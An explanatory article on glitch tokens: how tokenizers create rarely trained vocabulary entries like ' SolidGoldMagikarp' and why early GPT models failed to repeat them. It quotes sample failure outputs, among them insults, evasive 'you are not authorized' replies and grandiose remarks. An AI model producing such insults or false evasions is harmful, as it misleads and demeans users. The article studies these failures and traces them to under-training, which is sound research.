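# Glitch tokens: why some strings made language models evasive or insulting

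## Tokens, embeddings and how a language model picks its next word

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model fail at simple tasks such as repeating a string. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which starts with a space. When asked to repeat it in early 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described this case in the post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They found more than a hundred such entries, and some of them drew excuses, insults or ominous remarks from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

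A language model receives text as numbers that stand for chunks of text, not as individual letters. It answers by computing, one chunk at a time, which number should come next. Copying seventeen letters can therefore be harder than it looks, even for a model that writes fluent essays.

### How text becomes tokens

The chunks are called tokens, and the program that cuts text into them is the tokenizer. Each token has a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token may be a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a few of the bytes a computer uses to store a Chinese character.

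Developers usually build such a list with byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted from an older file-compression method in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time held 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and had no entry for an unfamiliar name or a long German compound. Single letters would cover everything, but they make the text very long and slow to process. Byte-pair encoding is a compromise between the two. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text, joins that pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats this until the list reaches the size the developers want.

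A made-up example shows how a username can get its own entry. Suppose a small web forum has a member called samz who posts far more than anyone else, and the forum's text consists of four words, each with the space before it: " samz" nine times, " same" four times, " ham" three times and " so" twice. The tokenizer starts with eight characters (the space, s, a, m, z, e, h and o) and merges them as follows.

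| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences of the pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a" and "m" | 16 | "am" |
| 2 | space and "s" | 15 | " s" |
| 3 | " s" and "am" | 13 | " sam" |
| 4 | " sam" and "z" | 9 | " samz" |
| 5 | " sam" and "e" | 4 | " same" |

If the developers stop here, the vocabulary has thirteen entries, and number 12 is " samz". The username became a single token before the ordinary word " same" did because it appeared more often. The word " ham" still takes three tokens: the space, "h" and "am".

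To cut up new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. If "samz" comes at the start of a line, no space precedes it. Merge 1 still produces "am", but merge 3 applies only to an "s" with a space attached, so the process stops at "s", "am", "z". A human reader sees the same name with or without the space, but the model gets three different numbers here instead of the single number it gets when a space comes first.

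GPT-2, the OpenAI model whose tokenizer GPT-3 reused, works this way on a larger scale. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues started from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, so that the tokenizer can handle any text. Plain merging wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different kinds of character, with an exception for spaces. Because of that exception, many GPT-2 tokens begin with a space. In the full list of 50,257 entries, "David" is number 11006 and " David" is number 3271, as Willison (2023) shows in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*. The string " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43453, and "GoldMagikarp", presumably produced by an earlier merge that helped build the full name, is number 42202.

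### From a token to the next word

The model uses a token's ID number, which has no meaning of its own, to look up a row in a large table. That row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding, and it is all the rest of the model receives. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them. Tokens used in similar ways tend to end up with similar embeddings. When Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the embeddings into clusters, many of the clusters contained words with related meanings.

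The model adds a second list of numbers to each embedding to mark the token's position in the text, then passes the results through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. Each layer updates the numbers at every position using information from that position and the ones before it. At the last position, the top layer outputs a list of numbers called the hidden state, usually written *h*. The prompt can affect the next token only through *h*.

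Next the model needs a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Each entry has an output embedding *u*, as long as *h*, and its score is the dot product of the two: multiply the first number of *u* by the first number of *h*, the second by the second and so on, and add up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *s*ᵢ is the score of entry *i*, then

P(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

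where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. All probabilities are positive and they add up to 1.

This calculation is simple enough to do by hand if each embedding has only two numbers. Let *h* be (1, 2), and take three entries of the forum vocabulary with made-up output embeddings, (1, 1) for " same", (2, 0) for " s" and (−1, −1) for " samz". Their scores are 3, 2 and −3. Leaving out the other ten entries, softmax gives " same" about 73%, " s" about 27% and " samz" about 0.2%. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

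To repeat " samz", a model must use the embedding of entry 12 to produce an *h* that gives entry 12 the highest score of all the entries, rather than copy the letters. It could also write the name in smaller tokens, but then the embedding of entry 12 must carry information about the spelling. Training has made repeating ordinary words routine.

Some models keep separate embedding tables for input and output, while others use one table for both. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, gives equations for the first GPT model in which the same matrix embeds the input tokens and helps compute the output probabilities. GPT-2 also shares its table, but GPT-J, an independent model that borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, has two. The difference matters for untrained tokens, because a token's row in a shared table is used for both input and output.

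A setting called temperature affects how the model picks from the probabilities. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and in the example above the model would write " s" about one time in four. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring entry more likely. Dividing by 0 is impossible, so at temperature 0 the program takes the entry with the highest score. The model would then write " same" every time, and identical prompts should give identical answers.

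In practice, the same prompt sometimes gets different answers even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins saw this with many of their odd tokens and guessed that small rounding errors were the cause. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* reported that the probabilities of likely tokens in OpenAI's models could shift by about 1% from one call to the next, even with natural prompts. A shift that small doesn't matter when one token is far more likely than the others, but it can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. After one different token, the rest of the answer may be completely different.

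### Vocabulary entries with no training behind them

Training adjusts the model's numbers, including its embeddings, over a large amount of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The vocabulary is already fixed by then, because developers fit the tokenizer first. They often fit it on a smaller collection of text, which may not resemble the text they later use to train the model. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) attribute most glitch tokens to this mismatch.

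In the invented forum example, suppose that samz's posts contain only numbers and that the developers remove them before training the model. Entry 12 keeps its place in the vocabulary and its row in the table, but it never appears in the training text. If the model has a separate table for reading, the row stays near its random starting values, or moves towards zero if the training method steadily shrinks all weights. Willison thinks a real GPT-2 entry, " davidjl", probably began as the name of a prolific Reddit user.

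Even a single document can add useless tokens to a model's vocabulary. The makers of StarCoder2, an open model for program code, published the text used to build its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo searched that text and traced several long, useless tokens to one document, which repeats an enormous variable name to show how long names in Java can be.

Merging itself can also leave entries in the vocabulary that are rarely or never used. After merge 5, every " sam" in the forum's text is part of " samz" or " same", so " sam" no longer occurs as a token, whatever the developers filter out. Sennrich and colleagues noted in a 2015 footnote that "safeguar" remained a symbol in their data although every instance of it had become part of "safeguard". They encountered no such symbol when they tested their system. GPT-2 has a similar leftover in " practition", alongside full entries for " practitioner"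 and " practitioners". *A new class of glitch tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports only 13 examples of it in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text, and most of those are misspellings.

Comparing two models that share a tokenizer gives a rough check on how much the choice of text matters. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer was fitted to the same dataset the model was trained on. Land and Bartolo took the 993 entries that looked least trained and gave the model prompts in which any normal token would get a high probability. Only 10 of the entries stayed below 1%. OLMo, another model, uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 178 out of 993 entries stayed below 1%. One would expect a higher count when the tokenizer and the model learn from different text, but the models differ in other respects too, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

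Developers also reuse tokenizers in later models. Willison (2026) cites an experiment by the programmer William Liu in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, all gave the same count of 44,794 tokens. This suggests that GPT-6 still uses the GPT-5 tokenizer, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. Reuse is convenient and often harmless, but it means that each new model is trained on new text with an old list of tokens.

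### Under-trained tokens and glitch tokens

Writers often use "under-trained token" and "glitch token" to mean the same thing, which causes a good deal of confusion. An under-trained token is one that occurred too rarely in training for the model to learn what it stands for. The term "glitch token" describes behaviour rather than a cause, and covers any token that makes a model fail at simple tasks.

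The number of glitch tokens found in a model can depend heavily on whether they are defined by lack of training or by behaviour. Land and Bartolo looked for under-trained tokens and confirmed 556 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, about 0.4% of its 128,256 vocabulary entries. The usual range across the models they examined was 0.1 to 1%. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1, a close relative of the same size, to repeat each entry, spell it and count its characters, and they called an entry a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tests. By that standard, 22,026 entries (17.17%) qualified. A sixth of the vocabulary is unlikely to have gone almost without training. Counting characters is difficult for any model that receives a word as one number, and many familiar tokens probably fail for that reason alone.

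Rare tokens do not always misbehave. Land and Bartolo describe the relation between their measures of how well a token is trained and the model's behaviour as noisy. The same string can also be under-trained in one model and adequately trained in another. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which both use GPT-2's vocabulary, but did not list it for GPT-2 itself. OpenAI has never released GPT-3's internal numbers, so outsiders have to infer the cause from the model's behaviour and from related models.

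### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A model that has had only the training described so far is called a base model, and its only task is to continue text. It can still carry out some requests, because text on the web contains many requests followed by their fulfilment. For example, Radford and colleagues found sentences in GPT-2's training data that quote a French phrase and then translate it into English. A model that predicts such passages well has in effect learned some translation, and a prompt laid out in the same way will get it to translate. But base models don't follow requests reliably. After "Please repeat this word", a base model may produce the word, another request, or the next line of a story in which somebody made the request, since all of these occur in real text.

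Developers therefore usually train the base model further, on examples of requests with good answers and often on people's ratings of its replies. The result is an instruction-tuned model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on. The extra training changes the numbers inside the model, and so changes which continuations score highly. After a question, an answer now scores higher than another question. The tuned model still turns tokens into embeddings, computes *h*, scores the vocabulary and writes one token, even when the reply is an apology or a refusal. "Likely" here means likely by the model's own scores, which after tuning no longer simply predict what the web would contain.

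Rumbelow and Watkins used davinci-instruct-beta, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, for most of their experiments. ChatGPT had no temperature setting and was changing from day to day, and they assumed davinci-instruct-beta would be best able to follow such a simple instruction.

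## Early 2023: the strings GPT-3 would not repeat, and where they came from

People who worked with OpenAI's models knew " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a curiosity before anyone had tested the whole vocabulary. On 2 February 2023, a contributor to the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) named it as a favourite and suggested trying to make GPT-3 repeat it. Another contributor was already using models' answers to this kind of request to work out which models were related. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 very reliably wrote "distribute", text-davinci-002 wrote "disperse", and code-davinci-002 often wrote one or the other.

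Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published the first of their three posts on LessWrong three days later. They had found the same token by accident.

### A by-product of another project

At SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Rumbelow and Watkins were working on a way to find prompts that make a chosen word as likely as possible to come next. Their method adjusts a prompt's embeddings in small steps, each in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen word. Most positions in the space of embeddings don't belong to any token, so the method also has to keep the search close to the embeddings of real tokens. This depends on related tokens having similar embeddings, and the researchers used k-means clustering, a standard procedure, to see how the embeddings group together.

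K-means treats each embedding as a point in space. It picks starting positions as cluster centres, assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. A centre is only a position, so the researchers looked up the token closest to each one, expecting a word typical of the cluster. Instead, the same few strings kept coming up across runs, including control characters, " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". The token closest to a centre usually belonged to a different cluster.

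The researchers found that many of these tokens have embeddings very close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the average, while a typical token lies about 1.0 away. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the embeddings closest to zero.

A token in that position can be the closest one to many cluster centres at once. In a made-up example, six tokens lie at distance 1 from the origin of three-dimensional space, one in each direction along each axis, and a seventh lies at the origin. The tokens at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) form a cluster centred at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Each is about 0.82 from that centre, but the seventh token is only about 0.58 away. The three tokens on the opposite side form a similar cluster, and the seventh is closest to that centre too. The seventh can belong to only one cluster, and joining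 it would move that cluster's centre even closer to the seventh token. A commenter on the second post pointed out that this is a known effect, called hubness, which gets stronger as the number of dimensions grows.

However, closeness to the average does not reliably identify odd tokens. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found that odd tokens tend to be near the average in the smallest GPT-2 but among the farthest from it in the largest. In the largest model, the tokens closest to the average are common words such as " It" and " There". The farthest is "rawdownload", at a distance of 3.34, compared with a mean distance of 1.84.

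### Testing all 50,257 entries

The researchers searched the web for the strings and found nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT about them, and it answered "distribute". They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string, differing only in small ways such as "can you" or "could you" and single or double quotation marks.

Rumbelow and Watkins put every entry in the vocabulary into requests of this kind and sent them to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. A program compared each answer with the original string, ignoring capitals and quotation marks. The model repeated the vast majority, which left a few thousand candidates. The researchers gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asked it to repeat each list as accurately as possible, and dropped every entry that ChatGPT repeated correctly, which left 374.

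They sorted the 374 tokens by hand into about 133 "truly weird" ones and 241 "merely confused" ones. Most of the confused ones are the ends of familiar words. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". It could write these fragments but strongly tended to complete the word when asked for the fragment alone. The published list of weird tokens began with 133 entries and grew to 141 as more turned up.

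These counts are rough. An entry that confused davinci-instruct-beta but not ChatGPT dropped out at the second step, so the list probably misses some of the tokens that affected only GPT-3. The weird and confused categories also overlap. " Leilan" and "aterasu" are among both the 241 confused tokens and the 141 weird ones. The researchers called their search "somewhat ad hoc" and their working definition "somewhat fuzzy".

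### What the models wrote instead

When ChatGPT failed to repeat a string, it usually wrote an opening quotation mark and then stopped. For a handful of tokens, it reliably gave a particular wrong word for each: "182" for " TheNitromeFan", "reception" for " guiActiveUn" and "Followers" for " Smartstocks". When a long string contained a shorter one that ChatGPT also could not repeat, it sometimes wrote the beginning of the long string and stopped where the shorter one would have started.

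The answers from davinci-instruct-beta were far more varied. The examples below come from the first post, which includes the excuses and the remarks about authorization but not the strings that produced them.

| Kind of answer | String in the request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | not given | "I can't hear you." |
| Unrelated word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another string from the list | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
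| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Ominous remark | " externalTo" | "They're not going to be happy about this." |
| Absurd remark | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |
| Invented spelling | "SpaceEngineers" | "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" |
| Claim that the user lacks authorization | not given | "You are not authorized to access this information." |
| Religious theme | " Dragonbound" | "Deity" |

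Many of the wrong answers were related to the string. " Skydragon" produced "Dragons" and "Spirits", and "InstoreAndOnline" produced "Institute" and "Instruction". For " strutConnector" the model wrote "Comet", "Canyon" and "Cease", and in the examples where it spelled out an answer letter by letter, the answer always began with C-A-T. So the embeddings of these tokens carried some information about meaning or spelling, but too little for the model to reproduce the string.

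Rumbelow and Watkins described the remarks about authorization as a strategy of evasion, as if the model were telling users they had no security clearance. But several are stock website messages, such as "You are not allowed to post comments." Another answer in the same group is the standard announcement American broadcasters read when they test the emergency broadcast system. A model trained on web text would have seen sentences like these many times, whatever led it to write them here.

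The most frequent oddity was the model's use of " newcom", the beginning of "newcomer", in answers such as "The string ' newcom' is not a word." The string is an ordinary token that GPT models repeat without difficulty. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, though less often. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of preferring " newcom".

### How often the insults came

The three posts never give a rate for insults. The researchers tried 133 tokens in twelve requests each and ran many of the 1,596 combinations repeatedly, though rarely more than 15 times, which produced many thousands of answers. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of them contained " newcom", the only frequency they report for any kind of answer. The first post lists three answers under the heading "insults", which could be typical or could be three in several thousand. The researchers shared their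 recorded results for the first 73 tokens so that others could reproduce them, but did not publish a tally.

The summary at the top of the first post says that the failure "reliably insulted Matthew". Further down, the researchers note that repeating the request for "StreamerBot" often produced an answer like "I don't know what you're talking about" instead. They had not seen the model vary its answers at temperature 0 before. When asked for " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. According to a footnote in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, only two tokens gave consistent results across all twelve requests: " Dragonbound", which always produced "Deity", and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", which the model cut short.

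Small changes to the request also affected the answer. One of the most striking answers, "I am the great Dragonbound", came from a request with a stray quotation mark, and the researchers got a much duller answer when they removed it. The longest ominous answer, which spelled out letter by letter that nothing is fair in this world of madness, came from a request to repeat " petertodd", a token that was later the subject of separate posts. That request ended with "immediately!", which appears in none of the twelve standard versions. The published examples are therefore the strangest answers selected from many attempts, some with unusual wording.

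### Checks with similar strings and other models

Tests reported in Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* suggest that the strings' odd appearance did not cause the failures. ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but answered "182" when reporters asked it to repeat "TheNitromeFan". When they asked who TheNitromeFan was, it replied that 182 was a number and not a person. Watkins told the reporters that GPT-3 would have repeated "streamer dot" or "streamer clot" perfectly. These variants look as odd to a reader as the originals, but the tokenizer splits them differently.

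Vice noted that "TheNitromeFan" failed even without the leading space. But if the reporters typed the name after another word, the space between the words would have become part of the token anyway.

In a larger comparison in the second post, Rumbelow and Watkins tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-J could copy 85 strings from their list, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. Because both are base models, the researchers gave them a pattern to continue. Each prompt contained three strings, each followed by an exact copy, and then a fourth string for the model to copy.

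| Model | Strings from the list | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| Largest GPT-2 | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

All three models copied nonsense about as well as English, which is strong evidence that the particular tokens caused the trouble, rather than the unfamiliarity of the text. GPT-J is much bigger than either GPT-2 and copied every nonsense string, but it did worst on the list of odd tokens, so greater size did not prevent the failures. The largest GPT-2 did best, and it is the only one of the three whose odd tokens lie far from the average embedding. The researchers suggested that closeness to the average might make a token harder to repeat, but three models are too few to settle that.

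They also gave these models the original requests. The answers were mostly blander than GPT-3's and included a lot of apologies. Occasionally the largest GPT-2 wrote something grandiose, such as the opening of the Ten Commandments or "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world", repeated over and over. This model was never trained to act as an assistant, so a model can produce replies that sound like megalomania without that training. The post doesn't show how the models answered the same kind of requests with ordinary words, and a base model may well produce scripture after those too.

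### Readers, reporters and the patch

The discovery drew a lot of attention on LessWrong. The forum's page *Glitch Tokens* lists the first post with 679 points and 206 comments, compared with 113 points for the second post and 91 for the third. Readers searched for the origins of the strings, and some looked for meaning in the models' answers.

One commenter on the second post gave text-davinci-003 a list of the tokens and told it that they were a coded language in which a being described its internal state and objectives. The model answered that the being probably had ambitious aims and might be seeking knowledge or power. The commenter then toned down the prompt, saying only that the tokens might be a coded language and asking for a sentence in it with a translation. The model gave the translation as "The time has come to activate the plan." Another reader suggested trying random strings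 in place of the tokens. A follow-up used one of the prompts, which asked for a mysterious speaker with objectives, but included no tokens at all. The model still produced a message from "a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The first commenter found the result "superficially disappointing and deeply reassuring".

News coverage began within days and tended to confuse ChatGPT with davinci-instruct-beta, the model that produced the insults in the first post and that few members of the public had used. Vice's opening paragraphs list insults and evasion among ChatGPT's responses, although the article later attributes "You're a jerk" to an earlier model. Landymore repeated that list as a description of ChatGPT in *Entering These “Unspeakable” Words Breaks ChatGPT*. Felton (2023) wrote in *Entering These "Unspeakable" Words Makes ChatGPT Act Strangely, Researchers Find* that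 the bot "becomes downright insulting". One LessWrong reader reproduced the wrong words and the sudden stops but none of the insults, religious themes or ominous remarks, and asked whether the researchers had got those from ChatGPT or from GPT-3.

Accounts differ on which string GPT-3 answered with "you're a fucking idiot". In Vice, Watkins says it was "StreamerBot", but the first post records that answer for "?????-?????-". Since the model's answers varied, it may have given this one for both.

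Rumbelow and Watkins presented the episode to the press as a warning about reliability. Rumbelow said they were interested in why models behave unpredictably, especially when developers have explicitly trained them not to. Watkins thought the technology was advancing faster than people's understanding of it, and that a quick patch from OpenAI would not fix the underlying problem. OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment.

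On 14 February, nine days after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. It now handled the strings normally, while davinci-instruct-beta still gave strange answers in OpenAI's public testing tool. Even before that, ChatGPT's answer for " Smartstocks" had changed from "Followers" to "406" within a couple of weeks, and after that it stopped at the quotation mark. Nobody can now repeat the original ChatGPT tests on the version that produced those results.

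### Games, shops and garbled text

The third post appeared on the day of the patch and covered where the strings came from. Readers had already identified some of the sources in the comments, and later searches of OpenWebText revealed most of the rest.

A large share of the strings come from video games. About ten are from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, including " srfN" and " sqor", which occur in a saved game that a player uploaded to demonstrate a bug. "ForgeModLoader" and " UCHIJ" come from modified Minecraft logs, and "PsyNetMessage" comes from Rocket League logs. Programs write such files automatically and repeat the same labels thousands of times.

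Another group, which includes " Mechdragon", " Skydragon", " Dragonbound" and " Leilan", comes from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game whose characters include dragons and gods from several mythologies. The strings "uyomi" and "aterasu" probably come from it too. They are the ends of the names of the Japanese deities Tsukuyomi and Amaterasu. Three Japanese entries build up to a word for "thirty-one", which is the Japanese name of the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins. According to a reader, the chain once sponsored a dungeon in the game, with a series of puns on its 31 flavours.

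The strings "quickShip", "isSpecialOrderable", "inventoryQuantity" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are labels from the code behind online shops' product pages. The researchers found several of them together in the page for a dress. The owner of "TPPStreamerBot" identified himself in the comments. He had written the bot for fans of Twitch Plays Pokémon, an online event in which viewers steered a Pokémon game by typing into a chat window. Whenever the organizer wrote in the chat, the bot copied the message to a live feed on Reddit.

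Some entries come from damaged text. When software reads accented letters or curly quotation marks in the wrong format, it can turn them into the pair "ÃÂ", and repeated errors multiply the pairs. The vocabulary has entries for runs of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 such characters. Byte-pair encoding produces this doubling because once "ÃÂ" is a token, its most frequent neighbour in a long run is another "ÃÂ". In OpenWebText, every instance of the 64-character entry comes from archive.org, where one page contains about 200,000 characters of the pattern.

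Some of the strange answers make more sense once the source of the string is known. One reply to "ForgeModLoader" was "Hello, my name is Steve", and Steve is Minecraft's default character. "Deity" is a reasonable association for " Dragonbound" because many gods appear in Puzzle & Dragons. When a commenter asked text-davinci-003 for words related to " gmaxwell", the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, it listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", so it had evidently learned something about that token. Such matches are easy to overrate, though, since davinci-instruct-beta also introduced itself as Steve in reply to runs of "ÃÂ", which have no obvious connection with Minecraft.

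The string "?????-?????-", which prompted the crudest published insult, is still unexplained. It does not occur in OpenWebText. The shorter "?????-" occurs there three times, apparently where a web page failed to display a tweet in Hindi.

### From a username to entry 43453

The name SolidGoldMagikarp belongs to a member of r/counting, a section of Reddit whose members count upwards together, one number per post. When Vice reported on them, they had been counting for almost a decade and had nearly reached 5,000,000. The most active members had each posted tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers. Watkins found that six of the odd tokens were the names of people in the top ten of the group's hall of fame: SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks, Adinida and davidjl123, whose token leaves out the digits.

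The posts contain little but numbers, so the names must have come from the text around them. A collection of Reddit comments labeled with their authors would contain these names very often. The names could also have come from the hall of fame. A reader found them in files on the code-sharing site GitHub, alongside a program that updates the ranking. When Vice asked, TheNitromeFan guessed that OpenAI had copied an old database of the group's users. OpenAI has not published the text it used to build the tokenizer, so the exact source is unknown.

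The entry numbers show roughly how the tokenizer assembled the name. In GPT-2's vocabulary, entries 0 to 255 are single bytes, and the merges follow in the order the tokenizer made them. "GoldMagikarp", entry 42202, was therefore merge 41,947. The full name, with its leading space, was merge 43,198, presumably made by joining " Solid" to "GoldMagikarp".

The gap between the two merges probably comes from the way Reddit displays usernames. The site often writes "u/" before a name, as in "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", with no space before the name. These instances count towards "GoldMagikarp" but not towards the version with a space in front. The longer token was therefore less frequent, and the tokenizer created it later because it merges more frequent pairs first.

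Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that many strings on their list sit inside longer ones, and these related strings often have consecutive numbers in the vocabulary. Among the shop labels, "oreAndOnline" is entry 40240, "InstoreAndOnline" is 40241 and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" is 40242. These consecutive merges suggest that the shorter strings hardly ever occurred outside the longest one, which would make the first two entries leftovers of merging, like " practition".

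Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that shop pages, game logs and counting threads were largely missing from the text OpenAI then used to train the models. Counts in OpenWebText broadly fit this for GPT-2. " UCHIJ" occurs in 5 of the collection's 20,610 files and "catentry" in 4, while "EStreamFrame" and "assetsadobe" do not occur. But lack of exposure cannot explain why the list of 141 also includes ".[". That token occurs in 20,604 of the files and is common in Wikipedia articles, where a reference often follows a full stop.

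## 2023 to 2025: how missing training produces refusals, substitutions and insults

Most of the strings that Rumbelow and Watkins listed are far rarer than ".[", and the usual explanation starts from that rarity. *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* suggests that a model "doesn't know what to do" with tokens that hardly took part in its training, so its answers become evasive and erratic. Getting from a rare token to "You're a jerk" takes several steps, and some have better evidence than others. A short calculation shows how training affects a token that is absent from the data, and measurements in open models agree with it, but the explanation of the insults is still a conjecture.

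### How training pushes down a token that never occurs

During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. It measures the error as −log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability the model gave to the correct token *k*. This number is the loss, and with the softmax formula filled in it becomes

loss = −*s*ₖ + log Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Take any entry *i* other than the correct one. If its score rises by a tiny amount, the loss rises by exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) times that amount. This fraction is *p*ᵢ, the probability the model gave to entry *i*. The score is the dot product of *u*ᵢ and *h*, so when *u*ᵢ changes, the score changes in proportion to *h*. Multiplying the two gives the gradient, the direction in which changing *u*ᵢ raises the loss fastest:

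gradient = *p*ᵢ*h*.

Training moves each output embedding a small step against its gradient. For a wrong entry, this subtracts a small multiple of *p*ᵢ*h*. For the correct entry, the gradient is (*p*ₖ − 1)*h*, which points the other way, so training adds a multiple of *h*. A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct entry, so training only subtracts from its embedding. At each step, the embeddings of all such tokens move in the same direction, away from *h*, but by different distances.

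In the invented forum, the effect is visible after two training steps. Suppose a second member, tobz, also has a vocabulary entry, and the developers removed both members' posts. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the whole vocabulary is " same", " samz" and " tobz", and that each step subtracts the full gradient, which is far more than real training would subtract. The correct token is " same" at both steps. The hidden state is (1, 2) at the first step and (2, 1) at the second.

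| | " same" | " samz" | " tobz" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output embedding at the start | (0, 0) | (0.10, 0) | (0, 0.10) |
| Probability when *h* = (1, 2) | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Embedding after step 1 | (0.70, 1.40) | (−0.23, −0.66) | (−0.37, −0.63) |
| Probability when *h* = (2, 1) | 96.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Embedding after step 2 | (0.77, 1.43) | (−0.27, −0.68) | (−0.40, −0.65) |

For " samz", the first step is (0.10, 0) − 0.33 × (1, 2) = (−0.23, −0.66). The vectors for the two absent tokens started at right angles and are now only about 10 degrees apart. The second step moved them much less than the first because their probabilities had already fallen below 2%. If the hidden state (1, 2) came up again, each would have a probability of about 0.5%.

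In a real model, hidden states point in many directions, but as long as they have something in common, the embeddings of absent tokens drift away from the average hidden state. Each training step changes an embedding only along *h*, so starting differences in directions that hidden states rarely take can survive. Absent tokens should therefore share a direction without becoming identical. Land and Bartolo note that a constant component in the model's hidden states can then give the whole group very low scores at once.

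They also compared this prediction with actual token counts from OLMo's training text, which is public. The more rarely a token occurred in the first pass through that text, the more its output embedding resembled those of tokens known to be unused. The relationship held across ten orders of magnitude, so under-training is a matter of degree.

The same problems can occur in other companies' models, since most language models use softmax and train in this way. In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* listed glitch tokens found in about a day of searching two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

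### What the model reads in place of the string

A model rarely writes a token that was absent from its training data because the token's output score is low. When a user types such a token, the vector the model receives depends on whether it has separate tables for input and output.

With separate tables, an input embedding takes part in the calculation only when its token appears in the text. If the token never appears, its gradient is exactly zero, and only weight decay, the steady shrinking of all weights, can change the embedding. For example, if each step multiplies an embedding by 0.99997, only about 5% of its starting value is left after 100,000 steps. With or without weight decay, the model receives an embedding that training never adjusted to represent the string, and the later layers were never trained to process it.

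With a shared table, training does move an absent token's embedding, but only by treating the token as a wrong answer. The model then receives an embedding that resembles those of all the other absent tokens. The largest GPT-2, which has a shared table, shows signs of this. Rumbelow and Watkins list the twenty tokens farthest from its average embedding, among them " RandomRedditor", "embedreportprint" and several control characters. These tokens are unrelated, yet their distances from the average differ by less than 0.02. This is consistent with training having pushed them to the same place, but it doesn't prove it, because random vectors of 1,600 numbers also tend to have almost equal lengths.

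A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* wanted to check the explanation on a model with separate tables, and another pointed to GPT-J. GPT-J was worse than the largest GPT-2 at copying the odd strings, as another reader had expected. But Land and Bartolo also confirmed about three times as many under-trained tokens in GPT-J, 200 compared with 67, probably because its training text was less like the text used to build the tokenizer. So the comparison can't separate the effect of the tables from that of the text.

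A small experiment with text-davinci-003 suggests that the model mishandles only the glitch token itself. A LessWrong user left out the space before "SolidGoldMagikarp", so the tokenizer split it into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The model answered "solid sectarian", copying the ordinary token and replacing only the glitch token. When the user asked for "GoldMagikarp" with a space in front, the model repeated it correctly, presumably because the tokenizer splits that version into ordinary tokens.

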